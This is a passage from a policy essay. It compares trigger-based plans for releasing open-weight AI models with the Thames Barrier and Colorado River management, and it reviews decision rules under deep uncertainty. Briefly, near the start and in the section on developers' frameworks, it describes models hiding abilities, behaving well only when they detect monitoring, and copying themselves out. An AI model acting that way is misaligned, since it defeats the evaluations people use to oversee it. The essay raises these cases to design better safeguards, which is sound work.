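Proving that a miss rate is low enough is harder still. To be 95% confident that a trial misses less than 4% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on 74 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Even for 6%, they would need about 50. There are too few such models, and those that exist resemble one another. Testers could train models to hide an ability and see whether the trial catches them, but a model that learned to hide an ability without being trained to might behave differently.

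The −60 is therefore an optimistic assumption. Z.ai's two-week trial missed a weakness that a rival found within weeks, although this is only one case and the weakness was in the safeguards rather than a hidden capability.

Combining signposts may help. Suppose a capability test and a review of misuse during hosted access each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent and either one can stop the release, together they miss only 4%. They also produce more false alarms, wrongly stopping 19% of safe models if each alone stops 10%. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring could pass both. A measure of defences, such as how many users have installed the repairs, is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

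### NTIA's monitoring plan

In 2024, NTIA proposed that the US government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. Officials would keep a list of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. For each, they would choose leading indicators, set thresholds and prepare responses. NTIA particularly wanted independent or government audits of the most capable closed models, because restrictions on open models work best before anyone openly releases a model with a dangerous ability.

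The report's appendix works through one danger, that AI enables more people to make a weapon. Its two indicators are the training a person would need, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and how hard it is to get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. The indicators form a grid, and each square lists possible responses.

| Who could make the weapon with AI's help | Materials from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions | Materials from a heavily regulated supplier |
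|---|---|---|
| Someone with a specialised doctorate | Restrict the materials | Do nothing |
| Someone with a specialised master's degree | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Average person | Restrict models or materials, or control hosted fine-tuning | Restrict models |

Most usefully, the grid lets a government change the recommended response without changing the model. If a master's graduate could make the weapon from unregulated materials, the options include restricting open weights, but no further action is needed under the grid if the government heavily regulates those materials. The plan therefore includes the readiness of defences in its trigger.

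NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists, but the grid is still looser than the triggers in water planning. Most squares contain several responses, and the agency in charge may recommend none of them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* argues for stricter rules, under which specified capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access or independent review. Automatic rules make it harder for officials to put off an unpopular decision, but with tests this fallible, every false alarm would also lead to a restriction. A reasonable compromise would be to make minor, reversible responses automatic and leave more burdensome ones to officials' judgement.

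### What the United States built

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. The government now has part of that capacity in CAISI, which tests leading models and has measured how far several Chinese models trail the American frontier. This is much of what NTIA meant by collecting evidence. The public plan for evaluating and acting on that evidence is less developed.

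According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the executive order of June 2026 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, stress that the framework for developers is voluntary.

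A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary. Republican senator Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, arguing that open results help companies and researchers. CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it finished on 8 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, so the reported instruction did not stop all publication, at least for Chinese models.

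The government has a process for setting a threshold, but it covers only hacking, and the results are secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do well on the tests. But a hospital that needs nine months to prepare can't act on a classified warning. Officials could solve much of this problem by keeping the test questions secret but announcing when a model crosses the threshold.

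The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not yet cover open models. This gap affects the response to danger more than its detection, because closed models are the leading indicator for open ones. The order gives agencies a way to learn that a closed model is dangerous, but the public descriptions don't specify what agencies would do during the four to seven months before an open model catches up.

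### Warnings that someone can act on

Climate scientists have studied a similar problem with tipping points, at which a system such as an ice sheet or an ocean current changes abruptly and may not change back. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a point. Researchers look for this by treating each measurement as a fraction φ of the previous one, plus random noise:

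*y*(next) = φ × *y*(now) + noise

Here *y* is the distance from the system's normal state, and φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement. A steady rise in φ towards 1 is a warning that the system is recovering more slowly.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that this method works only when the pressure on the system changes slowly and steadily, the noise is modest, and the data are good. Otherwise, it can miss a tipping point or predict one that never comes. AI progress often doesn't meet the first condition, as the jumps of April 2026 showed, so even a well-understood statistical warning would be hard to apply to it.

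Du Plessis and colleagues' points about decisions transfer more easily. A prediction with no time limit can't be scored, so a warning should specify a period, as in "open models will be able to do this within six months". The value of a warning also depends on how much false alarms and misses harm the person receiving it, and on how much time that person needs to respond. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore expect different users to need different thresholds. A browser company that can release a fix within days could wait for a strong signal, while a hospital would need to act on a weaker, earlier one. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release who similarly notes that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

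Du Plessis and colleagues also cite research showing that an early-warning system needs a decision-maker who can act, as well as a signal that predicts well. For example, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model between those dates, when a test is most useful. The results were fairly reassuring, but if they had been alarming, neither government could have ordered a company in Beijing to keep the weights private. The governments could only have warned defenders, who would have had less than two weeks to prepare.

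Uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can also make people cooperate less to avoid it, according to evidence cited by Du Plessis and colleagues. Five AI companies might all agree not to publish a model that crosses a danger line, yet each could argue that its own model falls just short. If the companies agreed on a test before any of them had a model to release, they would have less room to argue this, even if the line the test drew were somewhat arbitrary.

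## How trigger-based plans have failed in practice

Flood and water agencies have used plans with signposts and triggers for almost twenty years, and some of them have gone wrong. Two have good public records. One protects London from the tidal Thames, and the other governed the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River until the US government replaced it in 2026. AI developers' safety frameworks are newer plans of the same kind and share some of the same weaknesses.

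### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Its operators close it when a storm threatens to push the North Sea up the estuary, and walls and embankments hold back lower tides. According to the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), these defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

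The agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its plan for the estuary in 2012. One of its main triggers is how often the barrier closes. The agency wants an average of no more than 50 closures a year, because each one blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, and a badly maintained gate might not close when needed to protect London. As the sea rises, engineers can stay within this limit by raising the walls upstream, which lets the barrier stay open on more high tides.

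The Thames Estuary planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that they could adapt the plan to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They fixed the height of each upgrade and left its date flexible. The agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

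By the 2021 review, the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, had been rising by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. Yet the number of closures showed no statistically significant increase, so the agency would not yet have acted if it had waited for a clear trend in closures. The barrier had closed more than ten times in only three of its years in service. One was 2013–14, when it closed 50 times, but a single bad year could not set off a trigger based on an average.

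It instead used a simulation, described in Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, that generates many possible combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow and counts the barrier closures in each. Newer climate data and the peaks of the natural tidal cycle both pointed to an earlier date for the upstream walls. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the revised deadlines.

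| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The plan had worked so far. The agency had measured a change in the sea, determined what it meant before any effect appeared in the barrier's own record, and moved a deadline with 27 years still left.

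In August 2026, however, The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Five years earlier, the agency had thought the 2070 date was unlikely to change. According to the Financial Times report, the barrier would close 50 times a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build.

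A decision in 2040 leaves just enough time for a 30-year project to finish by 2070. If London needs the new barrier in 2060, the project has to start by 2030, and for 2050 it should have started in 2020. Closures could also reach the limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due. A government in a hurry might build faster. Construction of the first barrier took only ten years, from 1974 to 1984, but it began 21 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

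In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke says she would feel much more comfortable with a decision on the Thames Barrier before 2040, and notes that nobody had planned for its 50 closures in 2013–14. The Environment Agency says it is assessing its options, including a replacement. On 6 August it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection.

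### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico, and its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, store water from wet years for dry ones. In 2007, after several years of drought, the Department of the Interior adopted rules that tied releases and cuts to the levels of the lakes. Anyone could check the levels, and each state knew in advance how much water it would lose. According to LAist's *Beyond awful Colorado River forecasts put water talks under pressure*, late in the rules' term, with each lake 31% full, the triggers cut Arizona's allotment by 18%, Nevada's by 7% and Mexico's by 5%.

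The triggers worked as intended, but the cuts were too small for the drought. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports that the river carried less water on average from 2000 to 2025 than in any other 26-year period in a reconstruction going back to 760. In seven of the 18 years from 2008, the flow was more than a quarter below its recent average. The government and the states agreed on extra measures in 2014 and 2019, and the government revised the rules in 2024, but the lakes kept falling. Reclamation, which runs the dams, now says the 2007 rules "have not sufficiently reduced risk".

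The level of a lake is also a slow signal. It reflects years of inflow and use, so much of the reserve has gone by the time it crosses a line. Under the 2007 rules, Lake Powell released an average of 8.5 million acre-feet a year, slightly more than the official objective of 8.23 million, while the river feeding it shrank. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) describes an alternative that would set each year's release at 65% of the river's average natural flow over three years. If that average fell by 3 million acre-feet, the release would fall by almost 2 million, however full the lake was. The department preferred a more flexible framework.

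According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *7.D. Background*, the 2007 decision also required the government to start reviewing the rules by the end of 2020. Interior Secretary David Bernhardt started the review a year early. The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* reports that the review concluded in December 2020 that the rules had been "largely effective". KSL's *US* (2020) reported that the review also found the rules had helped several states through a dry spell but were not enough to stop the reservoirs from falling.

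From 2021 the operators had to take emergency measures to keep Lake Powell above 3,490 feet. Below that level, water can leave the dam only through outlets that might not withstand long continuous use. The winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record. By August 2026 the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

Meanwhile, the states could not agree on what should replace the rules. *Feds to impose new cuts on Lower Colorado River states* (Maven's Notebook, 2026) reports that they missed a federal deadline in February 2026. Several meetings between the Interior Secretary and the seven governors did not produce a deal. The Interior Department had wanted new rules to last about 20 years, but it adopted a ten-year framework and plans to issue new rules within it every two years. *Future Colorado River Operations* (Bureau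 of Reclamation, 2026) summarises the first set, for 2027 and 2028.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Arizona, California and Nevada take 1.25 million acre-feet less each year |
| Lake Powell's projected level | Release 6 to 8.23 million acre-feet, keeping the lake above 3,510 feet |
| Lake Powell needs more protection | After consultation, release as little as 5 million and send water down from reservoirs upstream |
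| Lake Mead heading below 1,010 feet | Consult on further action |

The largest cut therefore no longer depends on a trigger. The three states give up a sixth of their usual 7.5 million acre-feet in both years, regardless of lake levels. If they carry out their own sharing agreement, Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*. The parties have just spent four years failing to agree, and if Lake Mead nears 1,010 feet, the trigger only starts more talks between them.

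Some of the decline was due to low snowfall, which the 2007 rules could not change. Reclamation warns that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the lakes. The rules gave cities and farmers some warning of what they would lose, and further agreements let the states manage shortages by negotiation instead of in court. But the responses in the rules were too weak for the conditions they met, so the plan needed three rounds of additional measures and then emergency action.

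### Developers' safety frameworks

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks under which they test their models for dangerous abilities and must add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a threshold. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, by Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam, discusses these policies, largely in versions from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic moves to a higher "AI Safety Level" when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels".

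The frameworks also specify who decides and what evidence they must document. As written, a promise to withhold a model until its safeguards are ready is firmer than the Colorado trigger at 1,010 feet.

Mengesha objects that all of this happens inside each company. Hospitals, cloud providers and regulators don't know what a developer will do after a model crosses a threshold, or what the developer expects of them. The companies also divide their policies by type of danger, and some plausible emergencies don't fit these categories. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety controls in a biology laboratory, or a model might copy itself out of a developer's computers but then fail to improve itself. In such a crisis, people would be discussing their responses for the first time.

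Mengesha reports that one clause lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The argument for this is based on marginal risk, since strict safeguards on a second model may then prevent little extra harm while driving away its developer's customers. Mengesha approves of stating such a condition openly, but points out that it loosens a commitment and does nothing to reduce the harm.

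The clause may also apply more often than it appears to. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing the threshold without adequate safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is then 67%, so the exception would apply in most years. Open-weight models make this more likely, because they trail closed models at hacking by only a few months and attackers can strip their safeguards. A frontier developer could therefore have grounds to relax its own safeguards within months of crossing almost any hacking threshold.

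A better clause would replace one duty with another. It could require a developer that relaxed its safeguards because of a rival to warn defenders immediately and pay for some of the repairs, which would still reduce harm after the rival's model was released.

### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a public registry to make such responses visible in advance. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that enables attacks on power companies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The public authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and everyone would practise the plans in regular exercises. The registry could restrict sensitive plans to the people who need them.

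The registry could have helped with the Chinese model Kimi K3, since defenders would have had less than two weeks to act on an alarming test result. A hospital group that had filed a ten-day plan for disconnecting its most exposed systems could have started it immediately.

Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying accidents so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. These regimes took decades to build, and many countries still lack the capacity to comply with the health regulations. Mengesha considers a worldwide AI registry unrealistic for now and suggests starting within single countries or between allies. A basic version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a government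 could try it cheaply.

The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. Organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out, and a complete set of plans might make people feel safer than they are. Companies could also lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list.

The Colorado record also suggests that a registry would not be enough. The states had a shared signpost that anyone could read, responses agreed years in advance and a public authority in charge, which is much of what the registry would provide. The reservoirs still fell to record lows because the planned responses were too small and the states could not agree on who should bear larger ones. A registry would help by showing when several companies' plans are inadequate together, but somebody would still have to make the companies do more.

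### Late signals and missed reviews

The time left before a deadline and the time needed to act can both change, so planners should compare them at every review. On the Thames, the agency found that planning higher walls downstream would take 10 to 15 years instead of five. The deadline was still 2040, so the latest start date moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

The best protection is to act on projections when the observed signal is slow or noisy. This can work, as it did on the Thames, where the simulation gained 15 years that the closure record would not have provided. But one projection is not enough. Within about three years of the update, officials were discussing much earlier dates for the barrier.

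It also helps to monitor the assumptions behind a projection. The Thames planners assumed that by 2040 forecasters would predict every high tide to within 20 centimetres. If forecasters miss that target, operators will have to close the barrier more often as a precaution, and the walls may have to be raised sooner. The agency therefore tracks the accuracy of tide forecasts as well as the tides. A developer makes a similar assumption about how quickly users install repairs.

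Monitoring can lapse. During the pandemic, the Thames agency cancelled its survey of public attitudes to flooding, so its ten-year review lacked one of the planned measurements. This did little harm because no deadline depended on the survey. But Mengesha expects AI monitoring to shrink to occasional check-ins if nobody keeps paying for data and analysts, and a developer might not notice the loss until it needed trend data.

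The Thames agency holds reviews every five years, a sixth of the 30 years a new barrier could take. At the same ratio, a developer with six months of lead time would review its signposts every month.

Writing a review date into the rules makes the review harder to skip. This worked for the Colorado rules, whose review started early. But the government was reviewing its own rules, and emergency measures began the year after it judged them largely effective. The Thames agency had Britain's Met Office check its findings on sea level and river flow, and outside advisers commented on the draft. Outside checking is a sensible precaution, though the two cases differ in too many ways to show how much it helped.

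### Moved triggers and missing authority

Planners sometimes have good reasons to change a trigger. The Thames agency changed its dates but kept the limit of 50 closures and the planned wall heights, and it published its evidence. The changes also brought expensive work forward, so the agency seems unlikely to have made them for its own convenience. Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none, by contrast, lowers the standard of protection.

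Developers could adopt the same division. A company might promise never to publish a model that gives attackers more than a stated amount of help, while remaining free to improve the test that measures it. Outsiders should be suspicious if the company proposes a looser threshold after seeing a model's results, but it could reduce that suspicion by applying the change only to later models. The Thames example is encouraging evidence for fixing the standard and moving the date, but it is a single case, and the agency had no competitors.

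A well-chosen trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the response. The Thames agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed flood defences, or 39% by length. In London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and bill the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to force owners to do the work. An early sign of the problem came when the agency's partners complained that they needed clearer roles. By then, the share of defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the 98% target.

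Naming someone to decide when the parties disagree is a partial remedy. The Interior Secretary could legally set new rules for the Colorado River without the states' agreement, so the river had operating rules for October 2026 even though the talks failed. However, the Secretary avoided fixing the most contested cuts for the full ten years, which suggests that legal authority can still be politically difficult to use.

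The natural default in a staged release is to keep the weights private until a named person or body outside the company approves publication. Requiring a decision by a deadline, with written reasons for any refusal, would make it harder for an overcautious reviewer to delay a harmless model indefinitely. This would work if the developer agrees or a government can impose it, but not for a foreign company outside that government's reach.

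### Interests that grow around the first step

The first step of a plan can create opposition to the second. Between 2009 and the ten-year review, the population of the area covered by the Thames plan rose by 14% and the number of homes by 17%. New riverside buildings can leave less room for higher walls, and their owners may object to walls that block their view. The agency has asked councils to include space for future defences in their riverside plans by 2030. It has also warned against ground-floor homes near the barrier, and The Greenwich Wire reports that Greenwich Council's draft plan now proposes taller buildings along one stretch of the river. It is too early to tell whether this will keep enough land available.

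The rules on the Colorado River encouraged water users to store saved water in Lake Mead as credits they could draw on later. This helped keep the lake up, but it also gave users a claim on the water when the lake was low. The rules for 2027 and 2028 therefore limit total withdrawals of these credits to 800,000 acre-feet and ban withdrawals if the lake falls below 1,000 feet. It is easier to set such a limit when users first earn the credits than after they have come to rely on them.

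Hosting an AI model can also give a company reasons unrelated to safety for publishing or withholding the weights. A company that earns a great deal from hosting has a reason to keep finding the model too dangerous to publish, while one that has promised customers the weights by a certain date has a reason to overlook a bad test result. Either company can reduce this pressure by announcing, before the first customer signs up, which findings would lead it to publish the weights and which would lead it to withhold them.

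Mengesha also suggests a financial penalty: an organisation would post a bond and lose it if it ignored its own trigger. The bond would have to be large. If a company would gain $200 million by publishing on schedule despite a bad result, and had an even chance of being found out, the bond would have to exceed $400 million for the company to expect a loss from ignoring the trigger. If outside testers had full access to the model and raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a bond of about $222 million would be enough.

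## Whether robustness methods decide better than expected value

The plans for the Thames and the Colorado ran into trouble because signals came late, responses were weak and nobody had the authority to do more. Planners who relied on expected value could have made the same mistakes, so these cases don't show which method makes the better initial choice.

Supporters of robustness methods make two claims that people often confuse, though a developer could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that robustness is a better decision rule, so a developer who has already scored each option in each future will choose more wisely by looking for the robust option than by weighting the scores by probability. The second is that the methods are a better process for people who disagree, whatever rule they finally apply.

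### The case for a single probability

The main argument for expected value is based on consistent preferences. Suppose a person can rank any two options and never ranks options in a circle. Suppose also that when two options have the same score in some future, the person would rank them the same way whatever that score was. Leonard Savage, who also proposed minimax regret, proved that anyone who meets these conditions and a few more technical ones chooses as if maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities. Strictly, the person maximises expected utility, which can give extra weight to large losses. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, count this foundation among the main advantages of the expected value method, although they were looking for alternatives to the method.

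A related argument is that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences run in a circle. Minimax regret allows this if a person compares options two at a time. Suppose three policies have these scores:

| Future | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Third | 30 | 10 | 0 |

When the choice is between X and Y, the largest regret is 30 for X and 20 for Y, so the person would give up a point to swap X for Y. By the same reasoning, they would give up a second point to swap Y for Z and a third to swap Z for X. They would then be back at X with three fewer points.

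The example shows that nobody should apply minimax regret mechanically to one pair of policies after another. It is less of a problem for a developer who compares all three policies in one table, where each has a largest regret of 30 and no swap looks worth paying for. A developer that has published the weights also can't swap back, so a release offers few chances to trade in circles. Savage's proof assumes that a person can rank every pair of options, which people under deep uncertainty say they can't do.

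Supporters of expected value also argue that people who refuse to state probabilities only hide them. This is true of some robust rules. McInerney and colleagues study one called "limited degree of confidence", which in its simplest form is:

score = β × expected value + (1 − β) × worst outcome

Here β is the decision-maker's confidence in the best-guess probabilities. In the release example, suppose the best guess for *p*, the probability of severe harm, is 1%. Opening the weights now has the highest expected value, but under this rule the developer stages the release if β is between about 56% and 99.7%, and keeps the model hosted if β is lower. Because severe harm is the worst outcome for all three options, lowering β has the same effect as raising *p*. A β of 99.7% corresponds to raising *p* from 1% to 1.3%, and a β of 56% to raising it to about 45%. A developer maximizing expected value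 would also switch to staging and then to hosted access at these values of *p*.

The equivalence no longer holds if the table includes the future in which closed models entrench someone's power. Entrenchment is then the worst outcome for hosted access, while severe harm is still the worst outcome for the other two options. The rule therefore scores each option by a different danger, and no single set of probabilities does that. So only some robust rules amount to expected value with unstated probabilities.

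### The case for a range of probabilities

In his best-known objection to using a single probability for an uncertain event, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls in 1961. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow.

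No single probability fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The choices also break Savage's condition about shared scores, since adding yellow to both bets should not change which one people prefer. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. McInerney and colleagues cite experiments in which most people would pay to avoid vague odds, although in some cases they preferred a little vagueness.

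Ellsberg's case shows how people choose, not how they should, so a supporter of expected value can treat the pattern as a mistake, like many others psychologists have found. The better argument for using a range of probabilities concerns evidence. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes the philosopher James Joyce's view that when the data are incomplete or ambiguous, a reasonable person's opinions should often be incomplete or ambiguous too. A developer whose experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10% has no good reason to believe 3.7% in particular, even though that is the average.

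Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a rule in 1989. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists their work among several approaches that represent beliefs with a set of probabilities. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, this rule produces both of the common choices. It favors red over black because red always has a one-in-three chance of winning, while black's chance could be as low as zero. It favors black or yellow over red or yellow because black or yellow always has a two-in-three chance, while the chance for red or yellow could be as low as one in three.

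*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) notes that people who use a set of probabilities and update each one separately can't always learn properly from evidence. Suppose a developer claims to know nothing about *p* and uses every value from 0 to 100%. After a clean but fallible test, each value between those extremes falls, but the set still covers the whole range, even after a thousand clean tests. Halpern and Leung instead give each probability a weight, so that those that fit the evidence badly can count for less. This helps, but someone has to justify the weights.

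A range of expected values can still rule out options when people can't agree on a rule for choosing within it. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) applies sets of probabilities to managing invasive crayfish. It eliminates any option whose highest expected value is below another option's lowest, which removed three of the alternatives in one comparison.

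In the release example, suppose everyone accepts that *p* is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected value of hosted access is then at most 15 points, while staging is worth at least 36, so the developer can rule out hosted access without settling on a probability. The developer can't rule out opening now, because it could be worth anything from −46 to 59 points. If the trial misses more than about 23% of dangerous models, the developer can't rule out hosted access either.

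### Robust satisficing as a rule of choice

Mogensen and Thorstad, two philosophers, examine whether robust satisficing is a sound rule for deciding under deep uncertainty. They start from the worry that a policy could be best under the best guess about probabilities but disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. This worry applies to the philosopher John Broome's advice to climate policymakers, which is to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value.

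They find that this worry also counts against many rules that use sets of probabilities. Philosophers sometimes compare such a set to a committee in which each member holds one probability. The next table applies several rules to the release example, with *p* between 0.1% and 10%.

| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option that is best for at least one member | Open now or staged |
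| Conservative | Only an option that is best for every member | Nothing |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | The option with the highest minimum expected value | Staged |
| Hurwicz | The option with the best weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Staged, unless the lowest has less than 12% of the weight |
| Starr's domain criterion | The option that is best for the most members | Staged or open now |
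| Robust satisficing, floor of zero | The option that is acceptable to the most members | Staged or hosted only |

The liberal rule permits opening now if even one committee member is optimistic, while the conservative rule lets a single dissenter veto any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and the Hurwicz rule use only the most extreme members and ignore the moderates. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the intuition behind robustness makes sense only if the number of members who support an option matters.

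Counting the values of *p* that favor each policy requires a scale, and the choice of scale can decide the answer, as it can when analysts sample futures. Staging is best for 88% of this range on a linear scale, but opening now is best for 56% of it on a logarithmic scale. The scale looks like a second layer of probabilities for how likely each value of *p* is to be right. Savage pointed out that anyone with this second layer can average over it to get a single value of *p*, in which case the developer is using expected value again.

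Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply, though they aren't sure how convincing it is. If the right response to poor evidence is a vague opinion, no member of the committee holds the one correct probability, so the measure doesn't represent how likely each member is to be right. But planners often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The reply fails for counts of futures, which robust decision making (RDM) usually relies on, because exactly one future will happen. An analyst who prefers a policy because it fails in 45 of 100 futures instead of 55 is treating the futures as roughly equally likely.

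Robust rules that don't count scenarios therefore depend heavily on the most extreme assumptions on the list. In Britain, for example, two scenarios out of 19 determined how much capacity electricity planners recommended. Counting scenarios requires weighting them, and the weights act like probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why a robust option should be acceptable under many probabilities instead of best under many. Suppose 60% of the committee thinks staging is best and 40% prefers opening now. If someone splits staging into a six-month trial and a seven-month trial, each might get 30% of the votes, and opening now would win. Under approval voting, members vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one trial would also vote for the other. Robust satisficing likewise avoids penalizing a policy for being split into similar versions,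 which matters because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

This works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. RDM analysts often define it as low regret, which is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. If nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

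A fixed threshold can still leave ties. In the table, staging and hosted access are both acceptable at every probability in the range. A careless reading of the rule would let the developer choose hosted access, even though staging has a higher expected value at each of those probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad would avoid this by using robust satisficing as a first filter, then discarding any option that is worse than another at every probability. They do not firmly accept or reject the rule, partly because other voting methods might be better than approval voting and need no threshold.

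### Robustness as a process

Helgeson, a philosopher who studies climate decisions, argues that the planners' methods mainly help people structure a decision. Decision theorists usually ask how to choose from a finished table of options and possible futures. Before that, someone has to think of the options and decide which differences between futures matter, and Helgeson suggests that this step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

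For example, in a 2012 study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, Brown and colleagues first asked under which combinations of rainfall and temperature the existing system would fully meet demand in fewer than 95% of years. This divided all possible climates into two groups, "too dry" and "wet enough". Scientists then had to judge only the chance of each group, which is much easier than estimating the probability of every possible climate.

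The break-even calculation for a release similarly simplifies the question. The developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 1.3%, and experts who cannot agree on an exact value might agree on that.

This simplification ignores how badly a system fails. In the Boston example, a system that meets demand in 90% of years and one that meets it in only 30% both count as failures. A study of water supply in southern California used scenario discovery to reduce 16 uncertain inputs to three and described the main dangers with two boxes. Nearly 40% of the futures inside the boxes were not failures, and a quarter of all failures lay outside them. The boxes also describe the failures of one favoured plan, so they may be a poor basis for judging its rivals. Analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the analysis with each option as the starting point.

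None of this requires a robustness rule for the final choice. A developer could use RDM to discover that slow repairs are the main danger, add faster repairs to the list of options, and then choose by expected value. The arguments about axioms and hidden probabilities therefore do little to weaken the claim about process. Lempert likewise presents RDM as a process that helps people work together to learn and reach consensus.

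### Comparisons with best-guess planning

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, made one of the most direct comparisons of the rules. They simulated a town that wants development but doesn't know how much pollution will turn its lake permanently cloudy. In the model, the amount of phosphorus in the lake changes each year as follows:

*X*(next) = *BX* + *b* + *L*, plus *r* if *X* has reached the threshold

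*X* is the phosphorus in the lake, *B* is the share that remains from the previous year, *b* is the natural inflow, and *L* is the town's pollution. The extra amount *r* is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model but could not fully reproduce the original results, so some of its figures differ. The town's best guess for the threshold is about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The exercise compares the strategy that is optimal under the best guess with a much more cautious one.

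| True threshold | Best-guess strategy | Cautious strategy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

The scores are the town's total benefit over 100 years, with later years discounted. The cautious strategy scores about 8 points lower than the best-guess strategy if the threshold is high, but 293 points higher if it is low.

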